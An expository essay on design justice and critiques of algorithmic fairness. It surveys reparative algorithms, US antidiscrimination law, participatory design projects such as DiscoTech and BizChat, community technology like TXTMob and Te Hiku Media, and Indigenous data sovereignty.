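Hoffmann (2019) develops this criticism further in *Where fairness fails*, arguing that fairness researchers have inherited three weaknesses of American antidiscrimination law. One is that courts looked for a culprit whose conduct had caused a specific injury, and treated everything else as background. Researchers similarly look for the biased dataset or the careless team, so they tend to overlook harms with no single source.

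Hoffmann also objects that lawyers and researchers look at one characteristic at a time, and at disadvantage without the advantage that goes with it. Testing a huge number of subgroups does not satisfy her, because she takes intersectionality to be a study of how institutions create and rank social categories. Lastly, she thinks lawyers and researchers focus too narrowly on rights, opportunities and money. For example, when a Google search for "black girls" returned degrading results, nobody had lost a job or a loan, and compensation would not have repaired the insult.

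Equal error rates can also have unequal effects. When a system wrongly flags people, those who are well off are more likely to have the time and money to contest the decision. This is Hoffmann's most practical point, because an organisation can act on it by offering a quick appeal or free help. Her larger recommendation, that researchers study the social order that data systems help to create, is harder to turn into a decision about a particular system. She says she offers no easy fix, and her discussion is limited to the United States.

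In *Algorithmic Reparation*, Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) blame the failures of fairness research on "algorithmic idealism", the belief that society is basically a meritocracy and that good enough data and mathematics will reveal it. They propose reparative algorithms that would take account of race, gender and other characteristics to send people resources that institutions have denied them.

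Davis, Williams and Yang's main example is a recruitment tool that Amazon began developing in 2014. The company left gender out of the data but trained the software on ten years of its own hiring, mostly of men. The software marked applicants down for signs that they were women, such as a degree from a women's college. Amazon tried to correct it, but the software kept picking up other signs of gender, and the company dropped it. The researchers would put gender back in and give women, trans and nonbinary applicants extra weight, with further adjustments for race, age and disability. They might also lower scores for stereotypical signs of white masculinity. They say a company that could not accept this should not use machine learning to hire.

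One proposal for risk scores such as those of COMPAS is to set a higher threshold for labeling Black defendants high risk and to correct for the effects of heavier policing. This would reduce the number of Black defendants wrongly flagged, but the tool would also miss more of those who are later rearrested. The proposal conflicts with Costanza-Chock's view that nobody should be improving these tools. The disagreement is over whether a prison system can use a reparative tool without becoming stronger. *Algorithmic Reparation* allows for both answers, since its options include "omitting and eradicating" systems.

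The meaning of "reparation" is disputed. In law it usually requires a wrongdoer, a victim and a link between them. Davis, Williams and Yang use the word more broadly because much discrimination has no single perpetrator, though they acknowledge that some theorists object. Zhang (2023), in *Redress and worldmaking*, applies the philosophical disagreement about reparations to housing, where a programme could either compensate people for past exclusion or try to build a different system. These aims need different data, since a lender compensating families for past refusals has to find out whom it refused, but a lender trying to change who owns homes in a city does not.

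There are still few attempts at algorithmic reparation to judge. Davis's short later essay, *Algorithmic reparation*, describes algorithms as an entry point, useful at a time when broader claims for reparations may be too big to succeed. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) examines the datasets of Tattle, an Indian civic technology group, as attempts to respond to harm and neglect. The researchers decline to say definitively whether such work can be reparative. That is reasonable for a case study, but the main question remains open five years after the proposal.

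### Who sets the target, and for whom

In the admissions example, Costanza-Chock has "the algorithm designers" debate and decide what is just, which fits poorly with a movement that wants affected people to lead. The phrase may only be loose wording in a thought experiment, but it isn't simple to say who should decide instead. Applicants from the group with too few places are affected, and so is anyone who would lose a place to them. A design justice team would follow the lead of those who have been harmed most, but to identify them it must first decide which past harms count.

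People disagree about whether algorithms should favour marginalised groups. In the experiments reported in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), participants judged algorithms used in hiring and criminal justice. Across political lines, they liked algorithms that ignored group membership and disliked those that favoured privileged groups. Liberals and members of racial minorities rated algorithms that favoured marginalised people about as well as the neutral ones, while conservatives and white participants rated them about as badly as those that favoured privileged groups. They disagreed partly because they had different ideas of who is marginalised.

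Choosing the groups is difficult even for people who share the aim. If the university wanted its new class to match the population on all six of Costanza-Chock's characteristics, the 64 combinations would average fewer than 16 students each, and many would miss their targets by chance alone. With fewer groups, the university could meet every target and still admit mostly the better-off members of each group.

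Philosophers do not agree on the underlying principle either. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka sort theories of justice into six families by what people are owed, who is owed it, and on what basis. In one family, social justice, marginalised groups voice their own needs and have them met. Others start from achievement or individual rights. They worry that researchers who treat one conception as obvious will silence people who hold another. Their scheme also raises a problem for the population target, because a group that defined its own needs might prefer better schools, or its own college, to 20% of the places at a college run by others.

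*Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) is a small-scale test of how an organisation might debate these questions. It studies Kiva, an American microlending charity whose website recommends loans to individuals, who lend small sums, often $25, to borrowers around the world. The researchers, one of whom works at Kiva, ran three workshops with nine employees from five departments. The employees designed fair search results for a new lender and fair recommendation emails for an existing one, and chose which considerations mattered most.

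They soon raised concerns beyond which borrowers get funded. Some were uneasy about photographs, because lenders probably prefer a large, smiling face. One suggested rotating loans through the best positions on the page, as some farmers' markets rotate their stalls. Another worried about "playing God" by deciding for lenders which loans deserved help. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues sorted these concerns into the treatment of people, the fairness of procedures and the distribution of results. They proposed indicators for each, such as how photographs affect funding and how many lenders rely on recommendations.

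Each workshop agreed on three indicators, but nobody could predict how improving one would affect the others. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues therefore plan to present the indicators on a dashboard, not yet built, as an aid to discussion. No borrower or lender took part. The researchers had no access to lenders' details for privacy reasons, and they cite language, logistics and ethics as obstacles to involving borrowers. Those difficulties are real, but they mean that staff choose what to measure. By the standards of design justice, this is an employer consulting its employees, who spoke on behalf of people in up to 79 countries.

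### What American law forbids

Costanza-Chock wrote in 2020 that an outcome-based approach was unlikely to advance in the United States, partly because it would often break antidiscrimination law. The Supreme Court had already ruled out racial quotas in university admissions in 1978, and in 2003 it struck down a University of Michigan formula that gave applicants from under-represented minorities 20 of the 100 points needed to guarantee admission. Reserving 200 places by race, or adding points to reach that number, would have failed under either ruling.

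Universities could still consider race as one factor among many until June 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard. The two main arguments for the population target are racial balancing and remedying general social discrimination, and Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion rejected both as justifications. He also criticised the universities' racial categories as imprecise. Universities may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life. The federal ban on sex discrimination in education does not cover admissions to private undergraduate colleges, so one of those could probably aim for a class that is 51% women.

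Since 1991, US federal law has barred employers from adjusting scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A lawyer might argue that software ranking CVs is not a test, but an applicant who lost a job because others received the extra points that Davis, Williams and Yang propose could still sue under the general ban on job discrimination. In June 2025 the Supreme Court made such suits easier for members of majority groups, ruling unanimously that they do not need more evidence than other plaintiffs.

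The federal government has also retreated from the part of the law concerned with outcomes. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employer or lender can be liable for a neutral-looking practice that harms one group disproportionately without good reason. An executive order in April 2025 made enforcing the doctrine a low priority for agencies, and in December the Justice Department repealed its own rules applying it to recipients of federal money. Neither step changed the 1991 statute that wrote the doctrine into employment law, so workers could still sue. In guidance issued in July 2025, the department also warned recipients against using neutral criteria, such as location, as stand-ins for race. The guidance is not binding, but a university that chose postcodes to reach a racial target would be taking a risk.

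Measuring outcomes by group differs from using group membership to decide a case. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, a law review article from before the 2023 ruling, argues that designers can take race into account in many ways, and that not all of them discriminate against white people. For example, a lender can compare several equally accurate models, choose the one with the smallest racial gap, and apply it to every customer without knowing anyone's race. Xiang (2021) suggested reconciling bias correction with legal precedent through causal methods, in which designers use race to cancel its influence on the data. These approaches look safer than a quota, though courts may still restrict them.

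Organisations often lack the data to judge an algorithm by either standard. According to Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences*, most legal and policy teams advise their companies not to collect sensitive demographic information unless the law requires it. A company that takes this advice cannot show that its software treats groups equally or that the results are just.

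### Whether a just outcome is another metric

Once someone has set a target of 200 places, checking it takes only arithmetic, and the target looks much like the metrics it was supposed to replace. It is close to demographic parity, an existing fairness metric that requires equal selection rates across groups. If the group supplied 1,500 of 10,000 applicants, equal admission rates would give it 150 of the 1,000 places rather than 200. Costanza-Chock instead compares the class with the population, and so counts people who never applied. Davis, Williams and Yang mention that one of them is developing tools to audit decision systems and optimise them to reduce inequality, which would require a measure of inequality.

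A university can meet the population target, or an equal error rate, without changing the schools that produced the gap. A lender can meet a target by approving loans that borrowers cannot repay, which leaves them with worse credit than before. Anyone using an outcome target therefore needs to check what later happens to the people selected.

Fairness researchers can also object that the critics oversimplify their field. Davis writes that fairness in computing, at its most basic, means erasing socially relevant differences so that models treat everyone the same. That description fits the Amazon tool, but Dwork and colleagues had rejected this approach in 2011, and equalising error rates across groups requires knowing who belongs to them. Technical corrections can also work, contrary to the claim in *Algorithmic Reparation* that they "invariably fall short". Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned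 women fell from about 21% to under 2% in little more than a year. The stronger criticism is that such corrections achieve their goal, but the goal is too small.

*Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compares 45 reviews of fairness research in software engineering with 25 papers from law, sociology and other human sciences. All 45 engineering reviews defined fairness as the absence of discrimination in how results are distributed. Most covered demographic parity, but only seven covered intersectional fairness, and four discussed building fairness into the design process. In the human sciences, 23 of the 25 papers treated fairness as a product of history and power. Eleven recommended involving the people affected, and seven argued that some technologies should not exist.

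The contrast partly results from how Valença and de Souza Santos chose the papers. For the human sciences, they searched only Google Scholar, and their criteria included papers that criticise engineers' approaches. Many of the engineering reviews also acknowledged that fairness depends on context and that statistical methods do not address the causes of discrimination, though engineers mostly continue to work on what they can measure.

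Valença and de Souza Santos give an example of what that part leaves out. In Rio de Janeiro, several Uber drivers were killed after navigation software sent them through areas that militias control. An auditor could find that the software gave every group of drivers equally quick routes and learn nothing about the danger. The remedy here would be for somebody who knows the city to tell the designers which streets to avoid, rather than reparation or a population target.

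Some philosophers keep fair procedure but add requirements to it. Hinsch argues that a selection procedure must impose proportionate burdens on individuals and be compatible with a just distribution across society. Loi and colleagues propose that, before using a piece of evidence against people, an institution should ask whether it would still be informative in a society without the injustices behind it. Crime records from a busy railway station would probably pass, because crowds would still attract pickpockets. Records from a neighbourhood that segregation and disinvestment made poor would often fail, and police should then be more cautious about acting on them. People can apply this rule without agreeing on a target, but they do have to agree on what a society without those injustices would look like and how much of the crime in a given street would remain.

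## How design justice has been put into practice

Before people can repair a harm or argue over a fair target, they have to know whom a system affects and who had a say in it. The Design Justice Network's *Principles for Design Justice*, a zine (a small self-published magazine) that grew out of the 2015 Detroit workshop, includes an exercise for finding this out.

A small group picks a real project and lists its "characters", or everyone in its story. They place each character in the Detroit groups' three overlapping circles, which show who takes part, who benefits and who is harmed. Next they follow the project through six stages: defining the problem, research, creative work, development, delivery and evaluation. They choose one stage to redesign and ask who should take part in it, what motivates those people, what they have to offer and which methods might suit. At the end, alone or together,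 they complete the sentences "Design justice is…" and "We do this by…".

### Running the exercise on a benefits tool

The exercise works on software too. Imagine that a state agency buys a program to check whether 10,000 people on a disability benefit still qualify. The program compares each person's file with wage, bank and address records, and stops the payment when they don't match. A group might sort the characters like this:

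| Character | Took part in the design | Benefits | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency managers | Yes | Yes, they spend less | No |
| Software company | Yes | Yes, it has a contract | No |
| Caseworkers | A little, near the end | Yes, they do fewer routine checks | Yes, they take the angry calls |
| Claimants whose records match | No | Yes, they fill in fewer forms | No |
| Eligible claimants whose records don't match | No | No | Yes, they lose their income |
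| Relatives of those claimants | No | No | Yes, they cover the rent |

The diagram separates two sets of claimants whom the agency would probably group together as users. It also includes the relatives, who never use the software.

The stages show where someone could have made a different decision. The agency would define the problem as paying people who no longer qualify, while claimants might say that people who do qualify keep losing their money over paperwork. These problems call for different software, and the claimants' version may call for none. Research would mean asking people whose payments had stopped what went wrong. The program records only that an address didn't match, but the claimant can explain that she was in hospital when the letter came. In the creative stage, the group might suggest that a caseworker phone people before stopping their payments.

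Fairness metrics would usually come in during development. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 no longer qualify. The program stops payments to 240 of them, but also to 5% of the 9,700 who do qualify, or 485 people. About two in three of the people who lose their payments are therefore entitled to them. An auditor could find the same 5% error rate in every racial group and pass the program. A claimant on the design team would be more likely to ask how those 485 people would support themselves without the payments.

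The simplest remedy, at the delivery stage, is for the agency to keep paying while a caseworker checks the claim. This would cost some money but require no change to the software's predictions. At the evaluation stage, managers would count the money saved, while claimants would count the days without income and the people who gave up.

The exercise asks the group to redesign only one stage, so their choice matters a great deal. If they pick delivery, they will probably produce a better letter and a quicker appeal. They are unlikely to ask whether the agency should buy the program unless they pick the problem-definition stage.

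A team of designers could also do the whole exercise without any claimants, guessing at what they would say. Designers often work this way with user personas, which are short invented profiles with a name and a picture. In *Design Practices*, the second chapter of *Design Justice*, Costanza-Chock reports finding no systematic study of whether diverse personas lead to less discriminatory designs. Nor has anyone compared using invented personas with putting the kinds of users they represent on the team. The main evidence therefore comes from individual projects.

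### A studio, a co-operative, a fair and a class

Una Lee, who initiated the principles, works as a facilitator for communities through her design studio, And Also Too. Her best-known work on technology is *Building Consentful Tech*, a zine she wrote with Dann Toliver in 2017. It applies to personal data a standard for sexual consent, which says that consent should be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. If the imaginary benefits agency paid only people who agreed to share their bank records, their consent would not be freely given. The zine's effect is hard to trace because designers can use it without reporting that they did.

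Most of the record of the other projects comes from Costanza-Chock, who helped run several of them. The accounts are therefore well informed about what happened, but they are not independent evaluations.

Research Action Design, a worker co-operative, does research and design with social movements. Beginning in 2015, it worked with Project South, an Atlanta organisation that trains community organisers, and two other groups on the Movement History Timeline Tool. Organisers use the tool in workshops to set participants' own struggles beside historical events. Costanza-Chock describes the tool's purpose but doesn't say how many groups adopted it.

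The community technologist Diana Nucera and the Detroit Digital Justice Coalition held the first DiscoTech on 12 December 2009 in a Detroit gallery. Visitors included older people, teenagers, hip hop producers, environmental activists and people on welfare. They could learn how to set up an internet account or build a computer from recycled parts. The organisers also interviewed and surveyed visitors and used the answers to plan new programmes. They later carried out many of those ideas with federal broadband money that the coalition won with the University of Michigan. This is one of the movement's better documented results, because residents' answers led to funded programmes.

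The DiscoTech format spread after the coalition shared it at the 2012 Allied Media Conference and published a guide. In 2014, students and staff from an MIT studio worked with local groups on DiscoTechs about surveillance in six cities, including Ramallah, Mexico City and Bangalore. Two years later, the studio worked with Research Action Design and others to support a series on worker-owned and other co-operatives in seven cities, from Oakland to London. This spread is evidence that organisers find the format useful, but not that visitors gained lasting skills.

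Participants in a DiscoTech don't have to produce anything new, so they avoid wasting effort on duplicating existing tools. Duplication can happen at hackathons, where teams of programmers compete over a day or a weekend to build a prototype. A practitioner at a civic technology unit in Microsoft told interviewers about speaking at a hackathon, where the practitioner listed seven existing tools for calling members of Congress and asked anyone planning an eighth to explain how it would differ. One of the winning teams still built a tool for calling Congress.

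Costanza-Chock began teaching the Codesign Studio, a course at MIT, in 2012. Each student team worked under a community organisation on a project the organisation needed. One team joined City Life/Vida Urbana, a Boston housing group that has fought evictions since 1973. Its communications director, Mike Leyba, worked with the students, and members gave feedback. Together they turned carnival games, such as whack-a-mole and the shell game, into games about the city's housing market. Organisers could set these up in public, attract a crowd and hand out a pamphlet on tenants' rights.

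Costanza-Chock tells the story mainly to show what the students learned. At a meeting, a new member described losing her apartment and sleeping in her car with her daughter. A computer science student said afterwards that something must be wrong with a system that let this happen, and Costanza-Chock took the student to mean "system" in the engineer's sense. The housing group got a set of games and a printed toolkit. The number of players who came to a meeting would help show whether the games worked for tenants.

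### What practitioners reported

The largest study of this kind of work is the Tech for Social Justice Project's *#MoreThanCode*. Research Action Design led it with the Open Technology Institute, part of the Washington think tank New America. From 2016 to 2018, they and their partner organisations interviewed 109 people and ran 11 focus groups with 79 more, mostly in the United States. Participants worked in government, companies, nonprofits and social movements. The partners designed the study and analysed the findings together, and Costanza-Chock was the lead author.

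Participants from all these sectors said community-led design was the most successful model. Projects without accountability to a community usually failed, they said, and so did "parachuting", in which a funder sends in outside technologists for a quick fix. In one example they gave, an iPad self-assessment for elderly people failed completely, and a brochure then did the job much better. In another, a team built a text-message voter registration service and added a way to vote. Text messages aren't encrypted, so a phone company, or anyone who could make it hand over its records, might have seen how people voted.

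One funder's story is more ambiguous. Her foundation paid for a tool to help low-paid workers claim a tax credit. The English version got a lot of use, but almost nobody used the Spanish and Vietnamese versions, and she didn't know whether the problem was the outreach, the culture or the technology. Spanish and Vietnamese speakers on the team might have identified the problem before the launch, but her story isn't enough evidence that they would have.

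The researchers asked each interviewee to suggest others and adjusted their outreach to reach a more diverse group. The sample is therefore not random, and the percentages describe only the people they spoke to. About half of the participants described racism, sexism or other discrimination in their work. Only 18 of the 96 people who filled in a worksheet on terminology identified with "public interest technology", a label that funders like.

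Another weakness of the finding on community-led design is that people were judging methods they had chosen to work with. The researchers asked these people how they evaluated their projects and found no common standard. Successes included new city laws on surveillance oversight, a community-controlled wireless network, and evidence of the effects of eviction that reached state policymakers. These are real achievements, but nobody had compared them with those of similar projects led by outsiders.

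The Tech for Social Justice Project criticised Code for America, which helped fund and advise the study, because it had not historically tracked or published the demographics of its staff. The project's recommendations are more specific than the principles. Funders and city governments could require each project to present a plan for community accountability at every stage. Universities could open technology clinics modelled on law clinics, where students learn by working for clients. Local boards could review design projects as some already review research.

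### Taking the principles to work

Most designers work for employers that have not signed the Design Justice Network's principles. In April 2020, at the launch of Costanza-Chock's book, someone in an audience of about 70 asked how to apply the principles at a car insurance company. Danny Spitzberg and Yindi Pei recall in the network's *Principles at Work* (2022) that the answer left some listeners unsatisfied. Eight people then developed a workshop in which small groups work through design problems that have no right answer.

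The group trained people who might try to apply the principles in their own jobs, but nobody took the principles into the insurance company itself. In two years, the group held nine workshops for more than 800 people. The organisers estimate that 80% of participants already knew some form of design justice, often from summer jobs or junior posts. They suggest using checklists for individuals, finding allies among colleagues, and mapping how a company makes its major design decisions. Such a map would help at an insurer, where the people who set the price of a policy may never meet the people who design the website.

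Spitzberg and Pei warn that colleagues may find the language of design justice alienating, and that an employee who keeps raising it can end up with responsibility for ethics but no power to change anything. The group therefore talked of a "Trojan Horse approach" and was planning to drop "Design Justice" from the workshop's title. That may attract more people, but it also makes it harder for a company's staff to know what they are being asked to support.

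Companies can borrow the language as well. M Strickland, a design researcher writing in the same zine, was the only trans person on a team studying workplace discrimination against trans people. One interviewee hinted that they would use different pronouns if they had more support. When Strickland offered to use those pronouns, the boss threatened to fire Strickland for "biasing the data". On another project, a boss who wanted Strickland to press a distressed interviewee for more detail also told Strickland to "lean into discomfort", a phrase activists use to ask people with power to listen. The bosses' side isn't on record, but these episodes show how an employer can use a movement's language without giving up any authority.

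### Generative AI in Pretoria and Pittsburgh

Researchers have begun to apply design justice to generative AI, the software that produces text and images. The largest effort so far under that name was a two-week institute in Pretoria, from 30 June to 13 July 2024, organised by scholars from Rutgers University, the University of Pretoria and three other universities. One organiser was the director of RegNet, a governance research school at the Australian National University. Her highlight was a DiscoTech where residents and scholars tried out tools together, according to RegNet's *Innovative approaches to AI ethics at the Global Humanities Institute*.

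UConn Today's *Design Justice AI Initiative Encourages International Collaboration on Emerging Questions* reports that the institute had $250,000 from the Mellon Foundation and planned to fund up to 20 scholars. The scholars were to explore how generative AI could be inclusive, "rather than rejecting" it outright. In the terms of the zine exercise, the organisers had defined part of the problem before any community joined in. Rejection still came up when one speaker, John Noel Viaña, discussed whether chatbots should have any role in mental health care, especially for people from ethnic minorities.

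The RAD Collaboratory's *Design Justice AI* lists four panels at a one-day follow-up that Rutgers held on 8 May 2025. Two speakers came from the Design Justice Network, and two others discussed adapting large language models to African languages for which little data exists. The organisers planned a digital repository of findings and research templates, and laboratories where researchers would work with communities. Their accounts cover discussions, plans and what participants enjoyed, but include no measured outcomes for the participants or any AI system.

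*Towards Designing for Resilience* (Romero Lauro, Gautam and Kotturi, 2026) describes BizChat, a tool that researchers built and gave to people to use in Pittsburgh. It helps owners of very small businesses write the business plans that lenders and grant-makers ask for. The researchers call their method community-based participatory research, which is closely related to design justice. Their earlier workshops with local entrepreneurs had shown that some people struggled with typing or saving files before they got to AI. They worked with Prototype PGH, a feminist makerspace that one of them had belonged to for years, and held four workshops there between January and August 2025.

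A user gives BizChat the address of a website or answers questions in a chat. The program works out which details are missing, asks for them, and drafts each section of the plan. The user can then edit the draft by typing or speaking. Of the 48 people who used BizChat, 18 declined to let the researchers study them but could still use every feature. The researchers analysed usage records for the other 30 and interviewed eight people from the workshops and two who support local businesses.

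Two interviewees said their previous plans had taken six months and BizChat produced a draft in an hour or less. One of them, a jewellery and clothing designer, used her plan to win a place at a major fashion event, though a friend had helped her with the financial projections.

The usage records are less encouraging about what people learned. After the first draft, users on average edited the text directly less than once and accepted fewer than one of BizChat's suggested changes. A business adviser worried that BizChat might invent convincing details, or help people get money for businesses they weren't ready to run. Nobody formally evaluated the quality of the plans. Ten people answered a survey at the start and only four at the end, too few to show whether anyone's confidence changed.

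The researchers had also left AI out of the publicity because they thought mentioning it would put people off. One interviewee, the communications director of a makerspace, had never opened ChatGPT and objected to AI on political, environmental and creative grounds. She thought the omission helped make AI seem normal and made it harder for people to stay away. Romero Lauro and colleagues accept the criticism and recommend naming AI from the start.

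### Consultation that changes nothing

How much influence participants have depends on who makes the final decision. In 2020, Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss and colleagues argued that participation is no quick fix for machine learning, because the word covers very different arrangements. It can refer to people who label images for a developer, usually for little pay or credit, or to residents at a consultation whom the organisation can ignore. Neither group has the lasting share of power that justice would require. Abeba Birhane and colleagues, whom Romero Lauro and colleagues cite, have warned of co-optation, in which an institution adopts participatory methods but keeps the power.

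In 2016, after pressure from users, the dating app Tinder let them display genders other than man and woman, but Costanza-Chock found that the settings that decided who saw whom still had only two options. In Barcelona, the city government planned a public workshop with digital manufacturing tools for every neighbourhood, and it displaced a food bank to open the one in one of the city's poorest districts. Activists occupied the building and demanded the food bank's return and more job training, which a public meeting about which machines to buy would not have addressed.

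Design justice responds by making the distribution of power visible and putting it in writing. Costanza-Chock suggests drawing a line that shows how much control the community has at each stage of a project, with its height based on Arnstein's ladder. BizChat's line would be higher where entrepreneurs' difficulties shaped the design, fall where the researchers wrote the code and controlled the publicity, and rise again where the makerspace had a chance to correct the findings. Costanza-Chock also recommends written agreements on roles, decisions and ownership, and advisory boards that can guide a project and own the result. These safeguards are sensible, but a board without a veto would leave the main problem in place. Disability activists got further because they also had lawsuits and legislation.

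### Unpaid work and the right to speak

Sharing control takes time, and most affected people have less to spare than the professionals do. Much of the work in *#MoreThanCode* depended on volunteers, and some participants said this excluded people who couldn't afford to work for nothing. The sociologists Sharon Zukin and Max Papadantonakis observed seven New York hackathons and concluded that companies use the events to get free work from people who hope for a career. Community workshops can also end up getting free work from the people who take part.

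Organisers can pay participants, provide childcare, food and translation, and share profits and credit. Without payment, the people who speak for a community will often be those who can afford to attend. These measures leave less of a project's grant for software. The Design Justice Network's unpaid steering committee admitted in 2024 that the network had itself had trouble following this advice.

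The word "community" can hide that problem. Jhono Bennett, a South African designer, writes in the network's workplace zine that his colleagues use it for poor people, mostly not white, whom they imagine as close-knit and in agreement. He blames this habit for ill-considered buildings that nobody needed. He advises saying which people one means, such as the churchgoers or the football players, and expecting several groups with different wishes. In the benefits example, a designer would have to say whether "claimants" included people who had already lost their payments and given up.

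Trust also affects who can speak. One BizChat user, who mentors young adults, wanted to run the workshop himself in his part of Pittsburgh because "If I did it, they'd believe it." He pointed to his tattoos of a local landmark as proof that he belonged. His credibility might get more people to try the tool, or to reject it if he found it inadequate. The researchers didn't follow up on whether he or anyone else held such a workshop.

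### Small projects and very large models

BizChat also shows how little control a local project has over a generative AI system. The researchers first used open models on a private server, but the models changed too quickly for a small team to keep up, and running them at a reasonable speed cost too much, so they switched to OpenAI's commercial models. Some entrepreneurs worried that their ideas would be stolen, but neither they nor the researchers could set OpenAI's data retention rules or choose its training data.

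Romero Lauro and colleagues propose that communities own the process rather than the product. Local facilitators could change the opening questions, choose how to introduce the tool, and send requests to the people who maintain it. This is a realistic aim for a makerspace, and it spares volunteers the work of running servers. But it falls short of the Design Justice Network's principle that communities should control the result. If the model's supplier raised its prices or withdrew the model, the facilitators could only look for another supplier.

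Leadership by the affected community is even harder to define for the general-purpose model underneath. Its users live in many countries and want different things from it, and the people it affects also include workers who label its data and writers whose text it was trained on. No single organisation could speak for all of them. Community leadership is easier to picture for a language model that serves speakers of one African language, who could at least argue with one another about its purpose.

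## Community technology built against dominant systems

In Kaitāia, a small town in the far north of New Zealand, a Māori media organisation trains speech recognition software on its own computers, using recordings that it won't release openly. Most people expect a large American company to make such software and keep whatever data it gathers. The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, writing in prison under Mussolini, used the word "hegemony" for power that rests on expectations like these. He meant rule through ideas that people accept as common sense, so that those in charge seldom have to use force.

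Counterhegemonic technology is built to challenge the dominant view of what technology is for and who controls it. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman applied Gramsci's idea of hegemony to AI in his essay "Gramsci's Nightmare". In *Te Hiku, Apertus and other smaller models for preserving small languages*, Tanglao (2025) quotes him as "inspired by" Te Hiku Media, an organisation in Kaitāia.

Inclusive designers, by contrast, widen access to an existing system. According to Te Ao Māori News' *Te reo Māori pronunciation to be improved on Google Maps* (2026), Google has worked with the Māori Language Commission so that its maps pronounce the names of New Zealand's towns and cities correctly. This improves the service for drivers while Google continues to run the map. A tribe that chose refusal would keep its recordings from such companies and might build nothing. Te Hiku Media combined refusal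 with building, declining to hand over its archive and then making its own tools.

### TXTMob and Twitter

On 29 August 2004, during the Republican National Convention, more than half a million people marched through Manhattan, most of them protesting against the war in Iraq. Costanza-Chock marched and then went to an activist media centre to check reports of arrests. Some organisers were using TXTMob, a group text-messaging tool built by Tad Hirsch, an MIT graduate student. Hundreds of people, mostly seasoned activists, used it to track the police, decide which street corners to blockade and correct false rumours.

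TXTMob cost nothing to run because it used a service phone companies offered for turning emails into text messages. The companies could have blocked it at any time, and Costanza-Chock thinks they would have if hundreds of thousands of protesters had signed up.

After the convention, Hirsch met other activist developers in Oakland to discuss what had worked. Several of them had day jobs at Odeo, a podcasting start-up that was running out of money when Apple announced a rival product. Odeo's staff spent a day presenting ideas for a new product, and the activists presented TXTMob. They explained that signing up was clumsy and that the free email route wouldn't work for more than a few thousand people. Within weeks, Odeo had built the first version of Twitter.

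Twitter's adoption of a movement's method looks like co-optation, because the movement got no control over the result. Hirsch doesn't see it as theft. He had shared TXTMob as open-source software, which anyone may copy and change, and he credits Twitter's team with the innovations that let it grow. He objects to the popular story that Jack Dorsey, a co-founder, thought of Twitter on a playground slide. He thinks this story leads people to depend on a few gifted entrepreneurs and forget the tinkerers who worked outside the market.

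Costanza-Chock proposes crediting community partners by name in agreements, press releases and patents. That would have corrected the history, but it would have given TXTMob's users no say in Twitter. When Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, the activists who organised on it had to accept his rules or leave. Activists who livestreamed protests similarly gave up control. They ran their own servers in the early 2000s, but most later moved to commercial services such as Facebook Live, which were easier to use.

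Adoption by a large company can also spread the protection that activists wanted. Developers from RiseUp, a collective that runs email and other services for activists, led the work on the encrypted messaging app Signal. WhatsApp adopted Signal's encryption method in 2016 and by Costanza-Chock's count had over 1.5 billion users. The company kept control of the app but gave up the ability to read messages in transit. Odeo, by contrast, took over a way of sending messages without taking on any obligation to its first users. Hirsch could not have insisted on one after giving the code away.

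### Residents studying the systems that track them

Some community projects produce knowledge instead of software. Our Data Bodies examined how data collection affects people in marginalised neighbourhoods of Charlotte, Detroit and Los Angeles. *Our Data Our Bodies* (Petty, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) reports on nearly 135 in-depth interviews. Organisers from the three cities, including Tawana Petty in Detroit and Tamika Lewis in Charlotte, worked with academics such as Seeta Peña Gangadharan in London, so residents shared control of the research with professionals.

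The concerns that came out of this work involved many institutions. Allied Media Projects describes people trying to cope with being profiled by the police, welfare offices, hospitals and "commercial predators", and with the emotional and physical toll. Residents also wanted to understand how these institutions share data. An auditor who tests one program at a time would miss much of this. A hospital's billing software might treat every group alike and still create a debt record that causes someone to lose an apartment.

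The team turned its findings into the *Digital Defense Playbook* (Gangadharan, Saba and Petty, 2018), a workbook of group activities and tip sheets in English and Spanish. Lewis started it by compiling quick tips from what people in Charlotte had told her. Mariella Saba, in Los Angeles, contributed an approach called "Power Not Paranoia", which grew out of work with the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition and residents of Skid Row. The playbook is meant to clarify the difference between being safe and being secure. For instance, cameras in a lobby might make a building more secure but make tenants who fear the police feel less safe.

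Allied Media Projects calls the tools "tried-and-tested" and says engineers and teachers responded well to early drafts, but it gives no figures on who has used them or what changed as a result. A workbook is also limited, since a tenant who learns how a screening score works still has to rent from the landlord who bought it.

In *Building Community Power to Take Back Our Data*, Abazajian calls on organisers to bargain over data collectively, perhaps through neighbourhood boards. She borrows the term "deficit narratives" from Maggie Walter, a scholar of Indigenous data, for statistics that describe a people only by what they lack. In response, she proposes, among other things, that communities keep their own records, as the archive project Black in Appalachia does.

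### Counterdata

Counterdata is information that people collect because an official body has failed to record something or has recorded it badly. Catherine D'Ignazio, a scholar at MIT, has worked with groups across the Americas that document feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. Many governments publish no such figures, or publish figures that activists distrust. Volunteers search the news for deaths, look into the circumstances and enter each case in a spreadsheet or on a map, often with the woman's name. Working with these groups, D'Ignazio and her collaborators designed software that scans news stories and emails likely cases to the volunteers, who decide which deaths belong in the record.

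A count based on news reports misses killings that journalists ignored, and journalists tend to pay less attention when the victim is poor, Indigenous or transgender. Such a count is therefore more useful for exposing an official undercount than for measuring a trend. If a ministry reports 200 feminicides in a year and volunteers document 300 under the same definition, the ministry's figure is too low, though the true number may be higher than 300. If the volunteers had found only 150, they would have learned little about whether the ministry was right.

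### Indigenous data sovereignty

Outsiders have long collected knowledge from Indigenous peoples without their consent or any benefit to them, which is one reason some Indigenous scholars refuse research altogether. Advocates of Indigenous data sovereignty claim that a people has the right to govern data about its members, lands and culture. Kukutai (2024) stresses in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that this right belongs to groups, whereas privacy law mostly protects individuals. This matters because one person's DNA also reveals information about their relatives, and a recording of one elder preserves a dialect that many people share.

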